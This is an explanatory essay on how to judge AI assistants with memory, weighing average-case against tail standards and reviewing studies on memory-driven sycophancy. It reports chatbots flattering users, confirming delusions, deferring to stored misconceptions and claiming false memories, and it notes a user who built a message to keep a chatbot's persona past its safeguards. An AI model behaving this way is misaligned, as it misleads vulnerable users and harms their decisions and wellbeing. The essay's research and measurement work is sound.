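# Judging an AI assistant with memory: by its average user or by its worst relationships

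## What is being judged: one model, many remembered users

An AI assistant with memory is a chatbot that keeps information about a person from one conversation and uses it in later ones. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all have this feature. For example, someone who has mentioned a nut allergy doesn't have to mention it again when asking for a recipe.

Memory also makes an assistant harder to judge, because its answer to a question then depends on who is asking and what that person has said over the past year. Without memory, an evaluator can expect much the same answer for everyone. A model with memory could serve nearly all its users well and still harm a small fraction of them over months of accumulated history. An evaluator then has to decide whether such a model counts as aligned.

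"Aligned" here means acting in the interests of the user and of other people the assistant's actions affect. Researchers also use the word more narrowly, for a system that does what its user or developer asks. An assistant that ruined its user by carrying out every request would be aligned only in the narrower sense.

### How an assistant remembers

A language model on its own carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Training fixes its weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns incoming text into a reply, and chatting with it does not change them. The only other information it can use is its context, the text it receives at that moment, which by default covers only the current conversation. Memory products overcome this limit by keeping information in external files rather than in the model's parameters. *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*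 (Ireri, 2025) gives the technical term for this, non-parametric memory.

To remember a conversation, the software may reduce it to short notes, such as "the user is vegetarian", either during the chat or afterwards. Or it may keep the whole conversation and index it so that a later search can find the relevant passages. The software stores the notes or index under that user's account. When the user opens a new conversation, it places some or all of the stored material in the model's context alongside the new message.

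Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a set of tests for memory failures, write the last step as a formula. User *u* has a store *M_u* of textual statements and types a query *q*. The model receives the prompt

p = [M_u ‖ q]

which is simply the notes and the query joined together, and the reply is a random draw from f_θ(· | p), the distribution of replies that the model gives to that prompt. The store has a subscript for the user. The weights, θ, do not.

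In principle, a company could retrain a private copy of the model for each user. Commenters under the essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* thought it very unlikely that ChatGPT works this way, because a personal copy would tie each user to the machines that hold it, and OpenAI needs to send traffic to whichever machine is idle. One added that users had probed ChatGPT's memory feature heavily and that it seemed to be ordinary search plus a written description of the user. These are outsiders' inferences, but they fit what the companies document. The essay itself is about future AI agents. It argues that a system that learns after release can acquire beliefs that change how it applies its values, so its alignment at release may not last.

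### Who writes the notes

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used real records to check whether users choose what goes into the store. The 80 participants, nearly all from the United States and Europe, had obtained their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI under European data-protection law (the GDPR) and donated them to research. Each had at least 100 conversations. ChatGPT saves a note by calling an internal tool, and those calls leave traces in the exported files, so the researchers could find every saved note and the user message that triggered it. They found 2,050 notes across 65 of the 80 participants.

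They then searched the triggering messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". Only 84 messages, about 4%, contained a request to save or change anything. ChatGPT had written the memories triggered by the other 96% without being asked.

A keyword search will miss some requests, so the split is approximate. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found nearly the same split in a very different group, 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It used trigger phrases in several languages and allowed for misspellings, and still classed over 95% of memory entries as automatic.

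Dash and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, label the notes. It classified 52% as having psychological content, mostly wishes and preferences, with some intentions, feelings and beliefs. One note recorded that a user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family, and another that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because doctors were hard to reach and money was short. Both a friend and a salesman would want to know these things.

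The same labelling found personal data in 28% of notes, using the GDPR's broad definition, which includes names. It found the legally sensitive kind, such as health or religion, in 7%. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes the whole 28% as sensitive data. The 28% and 7% figures are rougher than the others because the model's labels matched the researchers' only 74% of the time. Even so, about a third of participants had health information saved, although OpenAI had promised in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) to steer the system away from saving health details unless users asked.

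Most notes are more or less accurate. The paper's headline figure is that 84% are grounded in what users said, but the researchers measured this by word overlap and included earlier notes in the text they compared each note with. Against the triggering message alone, the overlap falls to 47%. The second check is a better guide. GPT-4o judged whether each note followed from the user's history, and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of that 9% may be supported by files that users had uploaded, which GPT-4o could not see. Errors are typically small, such as noting that a user likes Nirvana when the user only asked for bands like Nirvana.

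A note that was accurate when written can mislead later. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory tended to turn passing mentions of symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. Someone who had a bad week in March may still be recorded as an anxious person in November.

### From saved notes to the whole history

Both studies examined saved notes, the older of ChatGPT's memory mechanisms, which OpenAI first tested in February 2024. The main change came on 10 April 2025, when ChatGPT became able to draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as the saved notes. Paying subscribers got the upgrade first, and free users got a lighter version, covering recent conversations, from 3 June 2025. After the upgrade, a remark could affect a later conversation even if no note had captured it.

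OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the background process behind the change, which reviews many past chats and synthesizes a picture of the user from them. In June 2026 the company began rolling out a stronger version that also updates that picture over time, so that a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one.

According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can now draw on past chats, saved notes, standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. The system looks for relevant context only when this seems likely to improve a reply. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but the summary may omit details, and the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that influenced the reply. So neither a user nor an auditor reading the same screen can fully reconstruct why ChatGPT gave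 a particular answer.

Claude's design differs in its defaults. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported that Anthropic opened memory to free users in March 2026. Since August, Claude has saved topics during a chat instead of summarizing the conversation afterwards, according to Android Authority's *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (2026). Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that memory is on by default for individual accounts and that paying users can also have Claude search their old chats. Claude keeps health, religion, politics and similar subjects out of memory unless the user opts in, and keeps a few others, such as immigration status, out even then.

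Google gave Gemini memory in February 2025 and added personalization in March. Ireri wrote that October that Gemini could search earlier conversations, either unprompted or when the user referred to one, and that personalization was on by default.

None of these changes required a new model. A company can alter what the assistant tells millions of people by rewriting the memory software and leaving the weights unchanged. An evaluator who tested and approved the bare model in March 2025 would have learned rather little about what ChatGPT subscribers were using by May.

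### Two users and one question

Suppose two people, Marta and Owen, each ask the same assistant, "Should I put my savings into my cousin's restaurant?"

According to Marta's store, she is an accountant with a secure salary and likes blunt criticism. The assistant opens its reply to her with the failure rate of new restaurants and asks to see the cousin's accounts. According to Owen's store, he lost his job in spring, his family calls him a quitter, he prefers encouragement, and he has talked about the restaurant for weeks as his way back. The assistant tells him that backing himself takes courage and offers to help him plan the transfer.

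The same weights produced both replies, but each prompt began with a different set of notes. Two users with empty memory stores would also get differently worded replies, because the model samples its replies at random, but those differences would average out if they asked repeatedly. The difference between Marta's and Owen's replies is systematic and will still be there tomorrow. By then, Owen's store may also contain a note that he has decided to invest.

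Memory could have helped Owen. The note about his job was a strong reason to tell him to keep his savings, and an assistant without memory would not have had it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy for an underwater camera flash. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a generic checklist, and with memory it names the part that fits the user's camera. OpenAI chose this example, but the benefit is clear. Pulipaka and colleagues report that, on test cases selected to provoke flattery, stored notes very often tilt replies towards it.

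In the example, the model gives sound financial advice to Marta but not to Owen. A claim about the model is therefore a claim about a population of relationships, one for each user and their memory store. "The model gives sound financial advice" can be checked only once it specifies how the model does across that population.

### Relationships, harm and two standards

A *relationship* is one user's whole history with one assistant, including what the assistant has stored about that user. Four requests for recipes count as a relationship, even if the user feels no affection for the assistant. Deleting the notes does not end the relationship, because the earlier conversations happened and the user acted on them. Anthropic lets people import their notes from ChatGPT into Claude, and a user who does this starts a second relationship that includes notes from the first.

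A *harmful relationship* is one in which the assistant's conduct has left the user, or someone else, worse off beyond a stated level of severity. Misfortunes that befall a user whom the assistant treated well don't count. "Someone else" could be, for instance, a former partner whom the user tracks down with the assistant's help. Whoever applies the definition has to state the level of severity, because a wasted afternoon and a lost house both leave a person worse off.

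Showing that the conduct caused the damage can be very hard. Ireri discusses the lawsuit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, in which the complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory stockpiled intimate details about him and helped keep him engaged. She warns that definitive causal links between memory features and harm are difficult to draw.

There are two main ways to judge the whole population of relationships. On the *average-case standard*, an assistant is acceptable if the average balance of benefit and harm across all relationships is good enough. On the *tail standard*, it is acceptable only if the share of relationships that are harmful, or the harm within the worst share of relationships, stays below a set limit.

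The average-case and tail standards can favor different assistants. In a made-up example, assistants A and B each have a million users. A is mildly useful to most of them and seriously harms 50. B is much more useful to most and seriously harms 2,000. The average-case standard may well prefer B, because it counts the losses of those 2,000 but lets other users' gains outweigh them. A tail standard with a limit of one harmful relationship in a thousand accepts A and rejects B, however useful B is to everyone else.

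Neither standard requires that no relationship ever go wrong. The tail standard in the example accepts an assistant that seriously harms 50 people, and its defenders have to acknowledge that. People can easily mistake this standard for a demand for perfection and dismiss it as unworkable. A demand for perfection would be unworkable. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even one harmful relationship per million would mean hundreds of them, and no assistant on that scale, with or without memory, is likely to avoid them entirely. A test that every candidate fails cannot help anyone choose between A and B. Insisting on it amounts to arguing that nobody should offer such assistants at all.

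## Choosing what to count: messages, conversations, users or relationships

To apply a limit of one harmful relationship in a thousand, an evaluator has to count relationships. Most of the figures AI companies have published are instead shares of messages, conversations, or users active in a given week. All of these are small percentages, so readers easily mistake one for another, even though the same assistant can meet the limit in one unit and exceed it in another.

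### OpenAI's estimates, by user and by message

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress, both as a share of users and as a share of messages.

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
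| Suicidal planning or intent (users); suicidal ideation or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user figures are three to seven times the message figures, because a person in crisis also sends many ordinary messages. The gap for suicide would be wider if both columns used the same definition, because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

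Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users comes to 560,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania each week. The same signs appear in one message in ten thousand, a figure that could give readers a very different impression of the problem's scale.

The figures show roughly how many users are in a state where a bad reply could do serious damage. Neither column counts the people ChatGPT harmed. The 0.07% includes someone in a manic episode whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a doctor, but not someone who lost their savings by following its bad advice. As OpenAI points out, distress exists in every population, so many of the people counted would have been unwell without a chatbot.

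Rare conditions are also hard to count accurately. Suppose that 700 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It will flag about 1,700 people, and most of them will be false alarms. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It also notes that the categories overlap, so adding their figures together would count some cases more than once.

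The newer figures don't measure the same things as the 2025 percentages. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that ChatGPT now has more than 900 million weekly users, but the OpenAI self-harm results it includes are scores from simulated conversations. Applying the 2025 percentages to the 2026 user base would assume that neither the users nor the product had changed.

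### Anthropic's estimates, by conversation

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) counted conversations in *Who's in Charge?*. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for *disempowerment*. They define people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves someone in any of these directions.

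Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, the potential for reality distortion was mild if Claude let a mistaken statistic pass and severe if it confirmed a delusion about a government plot.

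Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In its own summary of the study, Anthropic puts severe potential for distorted value judgments at about 1 in 2,100 and for distorted actions at 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each kind were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Like OpenAI's figures, this last rate describes the user's state rather than the assistant's conduct.

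The study's closest measure of harm is *actualized* disempowerment, where the transcript contains signs that the potential for disempowerment became real. Sharma and colleagues found actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations. These users had apparently adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement, and some went on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, people's actions were distorted. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and came back regretting it.

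The researchers think these rates are probably lower bounds, since someone who acts on bad advice may never return to say so. Classifier errors could instead make the rates too high. When the researchers checked Claude Opus 4.5 against human labels, over 95% of its ratings fell within one severity level of the human's. This check is lenient, because on a four-level scale a moderate case that the model rated severe would pass. The 95% confidence interval for actualized reality distortion, 0.045% to 0.052%, covers only sampling error.

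In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true for all three kinds of distortion. Ratings fell below average when there were signs of actualized distortion in a user's actions or value judgments, but stayed above average when users had come to believe something false. People who volunteer ratings are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Even so, counting complaints to measure harm would probably miss many conversations in which users came to hold false beliefs.

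In the same rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the change was in Claude, in its users, or only in which users leave ratings.

The overall rates also depend on what people use Claude for. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of use. If coding traffic doubled, the overall rate would fall even if conversations about relationships remained just as risky.

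The most important limitation for judging an assistant with memory is that privacy restrictions confined the researchers to single transcripts, so they did not follow users across conversations. The 0.076% could therefore come from many people with one such conversation each, or from far fewer people who have them often.

### The same rate in two populations

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations with an assistant is harmful and that each user has 300 conversations a year.

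In the *scattered* case, failures strike at random, so every conversation carries the same risk. A user has a 0.999 chance of getting through one conversation unharmed, and a 0.999^300 chance of getting through the year. The share of users who meet at least one harmful conversation is therefore

1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

In the *concentrated* case, failures fall only on certain users, and half of those users' conversations are harmful. Then 0.2% of users carry all of them, because 0.2% × 50% = 0.1%, which is 1 in 1,000 again. With a million users, the two cases look like this:

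| | Scattered | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations in a year | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Users with at least one | about 259,000 | 2,000 |
| Users with ten or more | effectively none | 2,000 |

No one could distinguish these cases using only the conversation rate, however large the sample. If every user has the same number of conversations, that rate is the average of the users' individual rates, and very different populations can have the same average.

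Which case is worse depends on how much damage a single conversation does. If one is enough, as when an assistant explains a method of suicide to someone who then uses it, the scattered case has about 259,000 harmful relationships and the concentrated case has 2,000. If the damage builds up, so that it takes ten bad conversations to talk someone out of trusting their family, the scattered case has practically none and the concentrated case still has 2,000. A limit of one in a thousand allows 1,000 harmful relationships among a million users. The concentrated case exceeds that limit under both assumptions, while the scattered case far exceeds it under the first and meets it under the second.

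The same ambiguity affects claims of improvement. OpenAI estimated that a 2025 update led to 65% fewer responses in real traffic that fell short of its policies on suicide and self-harm. Suppose a developer cuts harmful conversations by the same proportion. In the scattered case, the share of users who have at least one harmful conversation falls from 26% to about 10%. In the concentrated case, if the cut is spread evenly, the same 2,000 users still have harmful conversations, about 52 a year each instead of 150. Some of these users may escape serious harm as a result, but the developer cannot assume that 65% of them will.

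Claude's 0.076% leaves the share of users affected just as uncertain. If each user had 300 conversations a year, about 20% of users could have had at least one conversation with severe reality distortion potential, or only 0.15% if half of the affected users' conversations were of this kind. Sharma and colleagues did not estimate the share of users affected, and could not have done so from single transcripts.

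An evaluator who can link conversations to accounts needs little extra data to tell the two cases apart. For each harmful conversation, the evaluator draws one more at random from the same user. This second conversation is harmful 0.1% of the time in the scattered case and about 50% of the time in the concentrated case.

### Evidence that trouble is concentrated

An assistant with memory is unlikely to fail purely at random. Owen's notes will be in his prompt again tomorrow, and any bias they introduced into the last reply will recur.

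OpenAI's table suggests that flagged messages cluster in fewer users than chance would produce, even within a week. The average number of flagged messages per flagged user is the message rate times the average number of messages per user, divided by the user rate. If users send 25 messages a week, about the ChatGPT average in mid-2025, then for psychosis or mania this is 0.01% × 25 / 0.07%, or between three and four. For emotional attachment it is five. If the psychosis or mania messages were scattered at random, about 0.25% of users would send one in a given week, instead of 0.07%. This calculation is rough, since the same person may be easier to flag from a week of messages than from one.

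In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) could link conversations to accounts because several of them worked at OpenAI. They ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness or dependence, and scored each user by the share of that user's conversations in which a given cue appeared. Most users treated ChatGPT in a fairly neutral or task-oriented way, and a small number produced a disproportionate share of the cues. In both these data and a 28-day randomized trial with 981 participants, the heaviest use was associated with more signs of emotional dependence.

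The study supports the claim that exposure is concentrated, but it leaves open whether harm is concentrated to the same degree. An emotional cue is not a harm, and lonely people may simply chat more. The study also focused on voice conversations and deliberately sampled some of the heaviest users. Its platform data collection began in late 2024, months before ChatGPT could draw on a user's whole history.

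*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who had reportedly suffered psychological harm from chatbot use. The logs held 391,562 messages, more than 20,000 per person on average. A language model labeled each message, and the researchers checked a sample of 560 by hand. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and more than 80% of the chatbots' messages had markers of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree at the expense of accuracy.

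These numbers cannot measure prevalence, because many participants came from a support group and the researchers left out logs with no evidence of delusions. But the 15.5% shows why the choice of unit matters. Even in relationships that had gone this wrong, about five out of six user messages showed no delusional thinking, so an auditor who drew one message at random would probably have seen nothing unusual.

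### A week or a year

OpenAI's 0.15% is a weekly *prevalence*, the share of users who show signs in a given week. Judging a year of relationships requires knowing how many different people are affected over that year, which depends on the *incidence*, the rate at which new cases appear.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show the signs in a given week but gives no figure for how long the signs last, so the yearly share is uncertain by a factor of about 50. With a fixed set of users, the yearly share is 0.15% if the same people show the signs every week, and 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%, if different people show them every week. If each affected person shows them in four weeks of the year, it is 52 × 0.15% / 4, or about 2%.

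Both ends of that range would be bad. A yearly figure near 7.8% would mean that many people pass through a crisis and that the assistant has a week to respond well to each of them. A figure near 0.15% would mean long episodes, in which notes from one bad week shape the replies in the next.

A weekly count also misses people who leave. If a user quits because the assistant harmed them, or dies, they drop out of the next week's figures, and the measured rate of harm falls. An evaluator can avoid this by following everyone who signed up in one month and counting how many come to harm within a year, whether or not they still use the product.

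### Heavy users and light users

So far every user has had the same number of conversations, but real use is extremely uneven. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, includes 47 conversation records donated by users of the companion app Replika, with a mean length of 564 turns and a median of 30. An average over turns would mostly reflect a few very long records, so the audit's dialogue-level analyses treat the material as 47 dialogues rather than 26,000 turns.

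Averages over users have the opposite problem, because they hide the heaviest users. ChatGPT's teenage users average under 15 minutes a day, but some of them, less than 2%, chat for over three hours without a break, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, which covers OpenAI's first report on teen use.

When some people use an assistant much more than others, the share of conversations that are harmful can be far higher or lower than the share of users who are harmed. Suppose an assistant harms 10 of its 1,000 users, and half of those 10 users' conversations are harmful. If they have 1,000 conversations a year each and the other 990 users have only 10 each, about 25% of all conversations are harmful. If instead the 10 harmed users have 10 conversations each and everyone else has 1,000, the share drops to about 0.005%, even though the assistant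 still harms 1% of its users.

Weighting by user is the natural choice for deciding whether people come out worse off, since each person counts once. Weighting by use suits a developer who wants to know how often the system misfires or how much work a team of reviewers will have. It also gives extra weight to established relationships, because ChatGPT users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The assistant has also had the most time to store information about these established users, so researchers studying the effects of memory might oversample them on purpose. They should then correct for the oversampling before drawing conclusions about users in general.

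### Harm that no single conversation shows

Suppose a woman has quarreled with her sister, and every few days she opens a new conversation to ask whether she should call. The assistant remembers how upset she was and suggests waiting until she feels ready. The advice is reasonable each time, but after eight months she still hasn't called, and her sister has stopped expecting her to. A reviewer who read the transcripts one at a time could rate every one of them harmless.

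Reading conversations in isolation also leads reviewers to flag harmless ones. A conversation in which the assistant plays a controlling husband looks alarming until the reviewer learns from earlier conversations that the user is writing a play.

One user studied by Moore and colleagues asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards. The user pasted the message into one new conversation after another, revising it along the way, until the chatbot claimed that the user had built a kind of consciousness. The user had in effect built a memory feature by hand. Any one of these conversations would have shown a strange opening message, but a reviewer would have needed the sequence to see the user and the chatbot developing it together.

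Sharma and colleagues expect small distortions to compound, because people who act on false beliefs end up in situations those beliefs produced. They ask for future studies to cover several sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

### What each unit is good for

Counting messages has clear advantages. It will detect a single catastrophic reply without waiting to see what happens to the user. Messages are also what a developer can change most directly, and there are enough of them to measure small improvements.

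The conversation is a better unit for anything that builds up over an hour. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes simulated mental-health conversations in which chatbots' concerning behavior increased as they went on, though in some conversations it hardly rose and in others it later declined. A sample of opening replies would have missed much of this. Using conversations as the unit is also a practical compromise on privacy, since a company can analyze them without assembling a file on each user.

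Counting users gives the result as a number of people, which is what regulators and journalists want to know. But the usual rule flags a user after a single flagged conversation, so false positives add up over a long relationship. If an assistant never harms anyone and a classifier wrongly flags 1 conversation in 1,000, the classifier will have flagged 26% of users after a year in which each has 300 conversations. Phang and colleagues noticed a smaller version of this problem, in which long conversations produced more false positives because any one message could trigger the label. Long relationships need a stricter rule than short ones, such as a minimum share of flagged conversations, or a review of the whole history after the first flag.

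The relationship is the hardest unit to count. A person or program must go through months of someone's private life and judge how the assistant contributed to the outcome, which may take a year to become clear. Automatic classifiers that keep only category labels, as in the work of Phang and colleagues, reduce the intrusion but don't remove it. Even so, the average-case and tail standards both concern how people fare over their whole history with an assistant, and the easier units are only proxies for that. A sensible evaluator would use messages and conversations to watch for trouble and test fixes, and would base the verdict on a smaller sample of complete relationships, drawn so that every user has a known chance of selection.

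Outsiders can hardly follow individual users over time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) tried to do so in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that has no account names. The researchers had to treat each scrambled internet address as a person, which they warn is far less reliable than using the account logins and cookies available for a dataset from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Their final sample had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million "users", or about 1.4 each, which is too few to show a relationship. To exclude shared networks, they had also removed every address with more than 161 conversations. The filter was reasonable, but it would have removed anyone who talked to the chatbot 300 times a year from a single address.

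## How memory and user feedback can turn a model against a few users

Even if an evaluator had complete records of users' relationships with an assistant and found that the harmful ones had the fullest memory stores, memory might not have caused the harm. People in trouble may talk to an assistant more than others do, which gives it more to save, just as sick people accumulate thicker medical files.

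Researchers can test whether memory changes an assistant's behavior by keeping the model and the question the same and varying only what is stored. Several groups have done this, mostly to measure sycophancy.

### Thirty-eight students and ten quarrels

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used conversation histories from real people. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked their everyday questions to a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini. Each student had one continuous conversation, with 90 queries on average.

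The researchers, from MIT and Penn State, then gave five models ten dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Each model answered without any context, then with a student's conversation in its context, and then with a memory profile, a description of the student that a language model had written from the conversation. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person asking had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

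| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the student's conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

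Gemini sided with the user in 30% of cases without a memory profile and in about 75% with one. GPT 5.1 hardly changed, so memory profiles don't always have this effect.

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole conversation it came from. One likely reason is that the prompt containing the profile also included an instruction to personalize the reply. The last column therefore shows the combined effect of the profile and that instruction.

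As a control, the researchers filled the context with ChatGPT-generated conversations unrelated to the student. These raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. For GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, the increase was close to that from the student's own conversation. Jain's explanation, reported in Zewe's MIT News article *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, is that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content.

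The changes in the table are estimates for students who were neither men nor liberals (eight of the 38), because the regression gave men and liberals separate adjustments. None of the adjustments was statistically significant, so the figures for the average student are probably similar.

The researchers also tested whether models mirror a user's politics. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain a possible government policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation matched their views. Adding the student's conversation made no significant difference on average, but the effect depended on how much the student had revealed. When a model could infer the student's politics very accurately, its explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when it could infer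 nothing.

Jain and colleagues could not test the memory features of commercial chatbots because companies don't let outside programs use them, so they built a simple version. The quarrels also came from strangers on Reddit, so no student received bad advice about their own life.

### What the notes leave out

Suppose Owen's assistant warned him in March that he could lose everything if his cousin's restaurant failed. If it saved only the note "user plans to invest in cousin's restaurant," its memory would include Owen's plan but not the warning.

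*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of loss makes models more sycophantic. The researchers used 398 multiple-choice questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas with two options and a widely agreed answer. For each one, a language model invented a user with a misconception that pointed to a particular wrong answer, and the researchers simulated a short conversation between that user and an assistant. Five models later answered the question with access to either the whole conversation or only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had extracted from it.

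The main measure was

sycophancy = P(y = b | y₀ = c)

where y₀ is the model's answer without any context, y is its answer with context, c is the correct option and b is the wrong option that the user's misconception supports. The condition y₀ = c leaves out questions that the model would have got wrong anyway.

On the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer 5.7% of the time when it had the full conversation. With notes, the rate was 18.1% for Zep, 34.3% for MemOS and 41.2% for Mem0. GPT-5.2's accuracy with Mem0 fell to about 56%, when guessing would have scored 50%. In science and medicine, the switching rate rose far less, from 1.1% with the full conversation to between 2.6% and 3.7% with notes.

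The paper also reports a 25-fold increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 1.6% with the conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. The ratio is correct, but it is so large mainly because the starting rate was so low. GPT-5.2's rate rose by 35.5 points, nearly as much as Sonnet's 38.6, but this was only a sevenfold increase.

The baseline here is a model given the full conversation, including the assistant's objections. Bensal and colleagues therefore show that notes are worse than the conversation they came from, not that memory is worse than no memory.

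Further tests support the idea that the notes omit the assistant's side. The researchers compared cases where the assistant had supported the misconception in an earlier conversation with cases where it had argued against it. With Zep, the assistant's objections cut sycophancy on the moral dilemmas from 24.8% to 15.7%. With Mem0, they made almost no difference (43.7% against 42.1%). But if the user had accepted the correction in the earlier conversation, Mem0's figure dropped to 6.9%. Mem0 evidently recorded what users said about themselves and little of what the assistant had told them.

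The wording around the notes also affects sycophancy. When the researchers presented the notes as ordinary chat history instead of as memories, sycophancy on the moral dilemmas fell from 31.2% to 20.0%. When they supplied the real conversation, the rate was 21.4% if they presented it as memories and 12.6% if they gave minimal instructions.

Notes can also help the model correct its mistakes. When the invented user was right and the model had at first been wrong, notes from Mem0 or MemOS led it to the correct moral answer about 87% of the time. That figure comes from few questions, because the model seldom erred without context. Still, if most users are right about most things, memory could improve the average answer while making answers worse for users who are badly mistaken, and anyone judging by the average could miss the harm.

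All these users were fictional, and human annotators found the moral conversations somewhat less realistic than real chat logs. Mem0, MemOS and Zep are products for developers, and the memory built into ChatGPT or Claude could do better or worse.

### Questions chosen to make models fail

The figure was much higher in PersistBench, where Pulipaka and colleagues ran 18 models on 200 test cases, each pairing a memory store with a question. The median model failed about 97% of them. A reply failed if it deferred to the user's stored beliefs or identity when the question called for an objective answer.

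The researchers had looked for pairs that would cause this. Their search program generated candidates, tried them on three models, and produced variations on the pairs that caused the most trouble. Human reviewers then checked that the results were realistic. The 97% is therefore a failure rate on selected hard cases and doesn't measure how often ordinary users meet the problem.

The scoring is also strict, because each model replied to each question three times and failed the question if any reply was bad. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 59% of the questions. If its replies had failed independently, a failure rate of about 26% per reply would have produced that score, because 1 − 0.74³ ≈ 0.59.

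Still, failures fell substantially when the researchers switched memory off, so the stored notes caused many of them. Claude Opus 4.5 made full use of the relevant notes in 98 of 100 tests where memory was supposed to help, yet it failed 87.5% of the sycophancy tests, so the failures did not come from poor memory in general. Another benchmark, *OP-Bench* (2026), includes a kind of flattery that only an assistant with memory can commit, in which it confirms that it remembers something that isn't in its memory store.

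Personal context can affect sycophancy, and researchers have also found that harmless personalization can make models less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

### A claim that outlives its conversation

The PersistBench researchers wrote the notes themselves, whereas in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the assistant decide what to save. They tested personal agents, which are assistants that keep files about their user and can carry out tasks. The agents ran on sixteen models in two open-source programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw.

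Each of the 1,600 tasks begins with a five-turn chat in which the user makes a questionable claim. In the paper's example, the user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and recommends cataloging everything instead. The researchers then erase the conversation but keep any files the agent wrote, and start a new session with three neutral questions. In the example, one question asks for a guide to decluttering a client's room. The agent had saved the user's preference, and it told the client to catalog every item.

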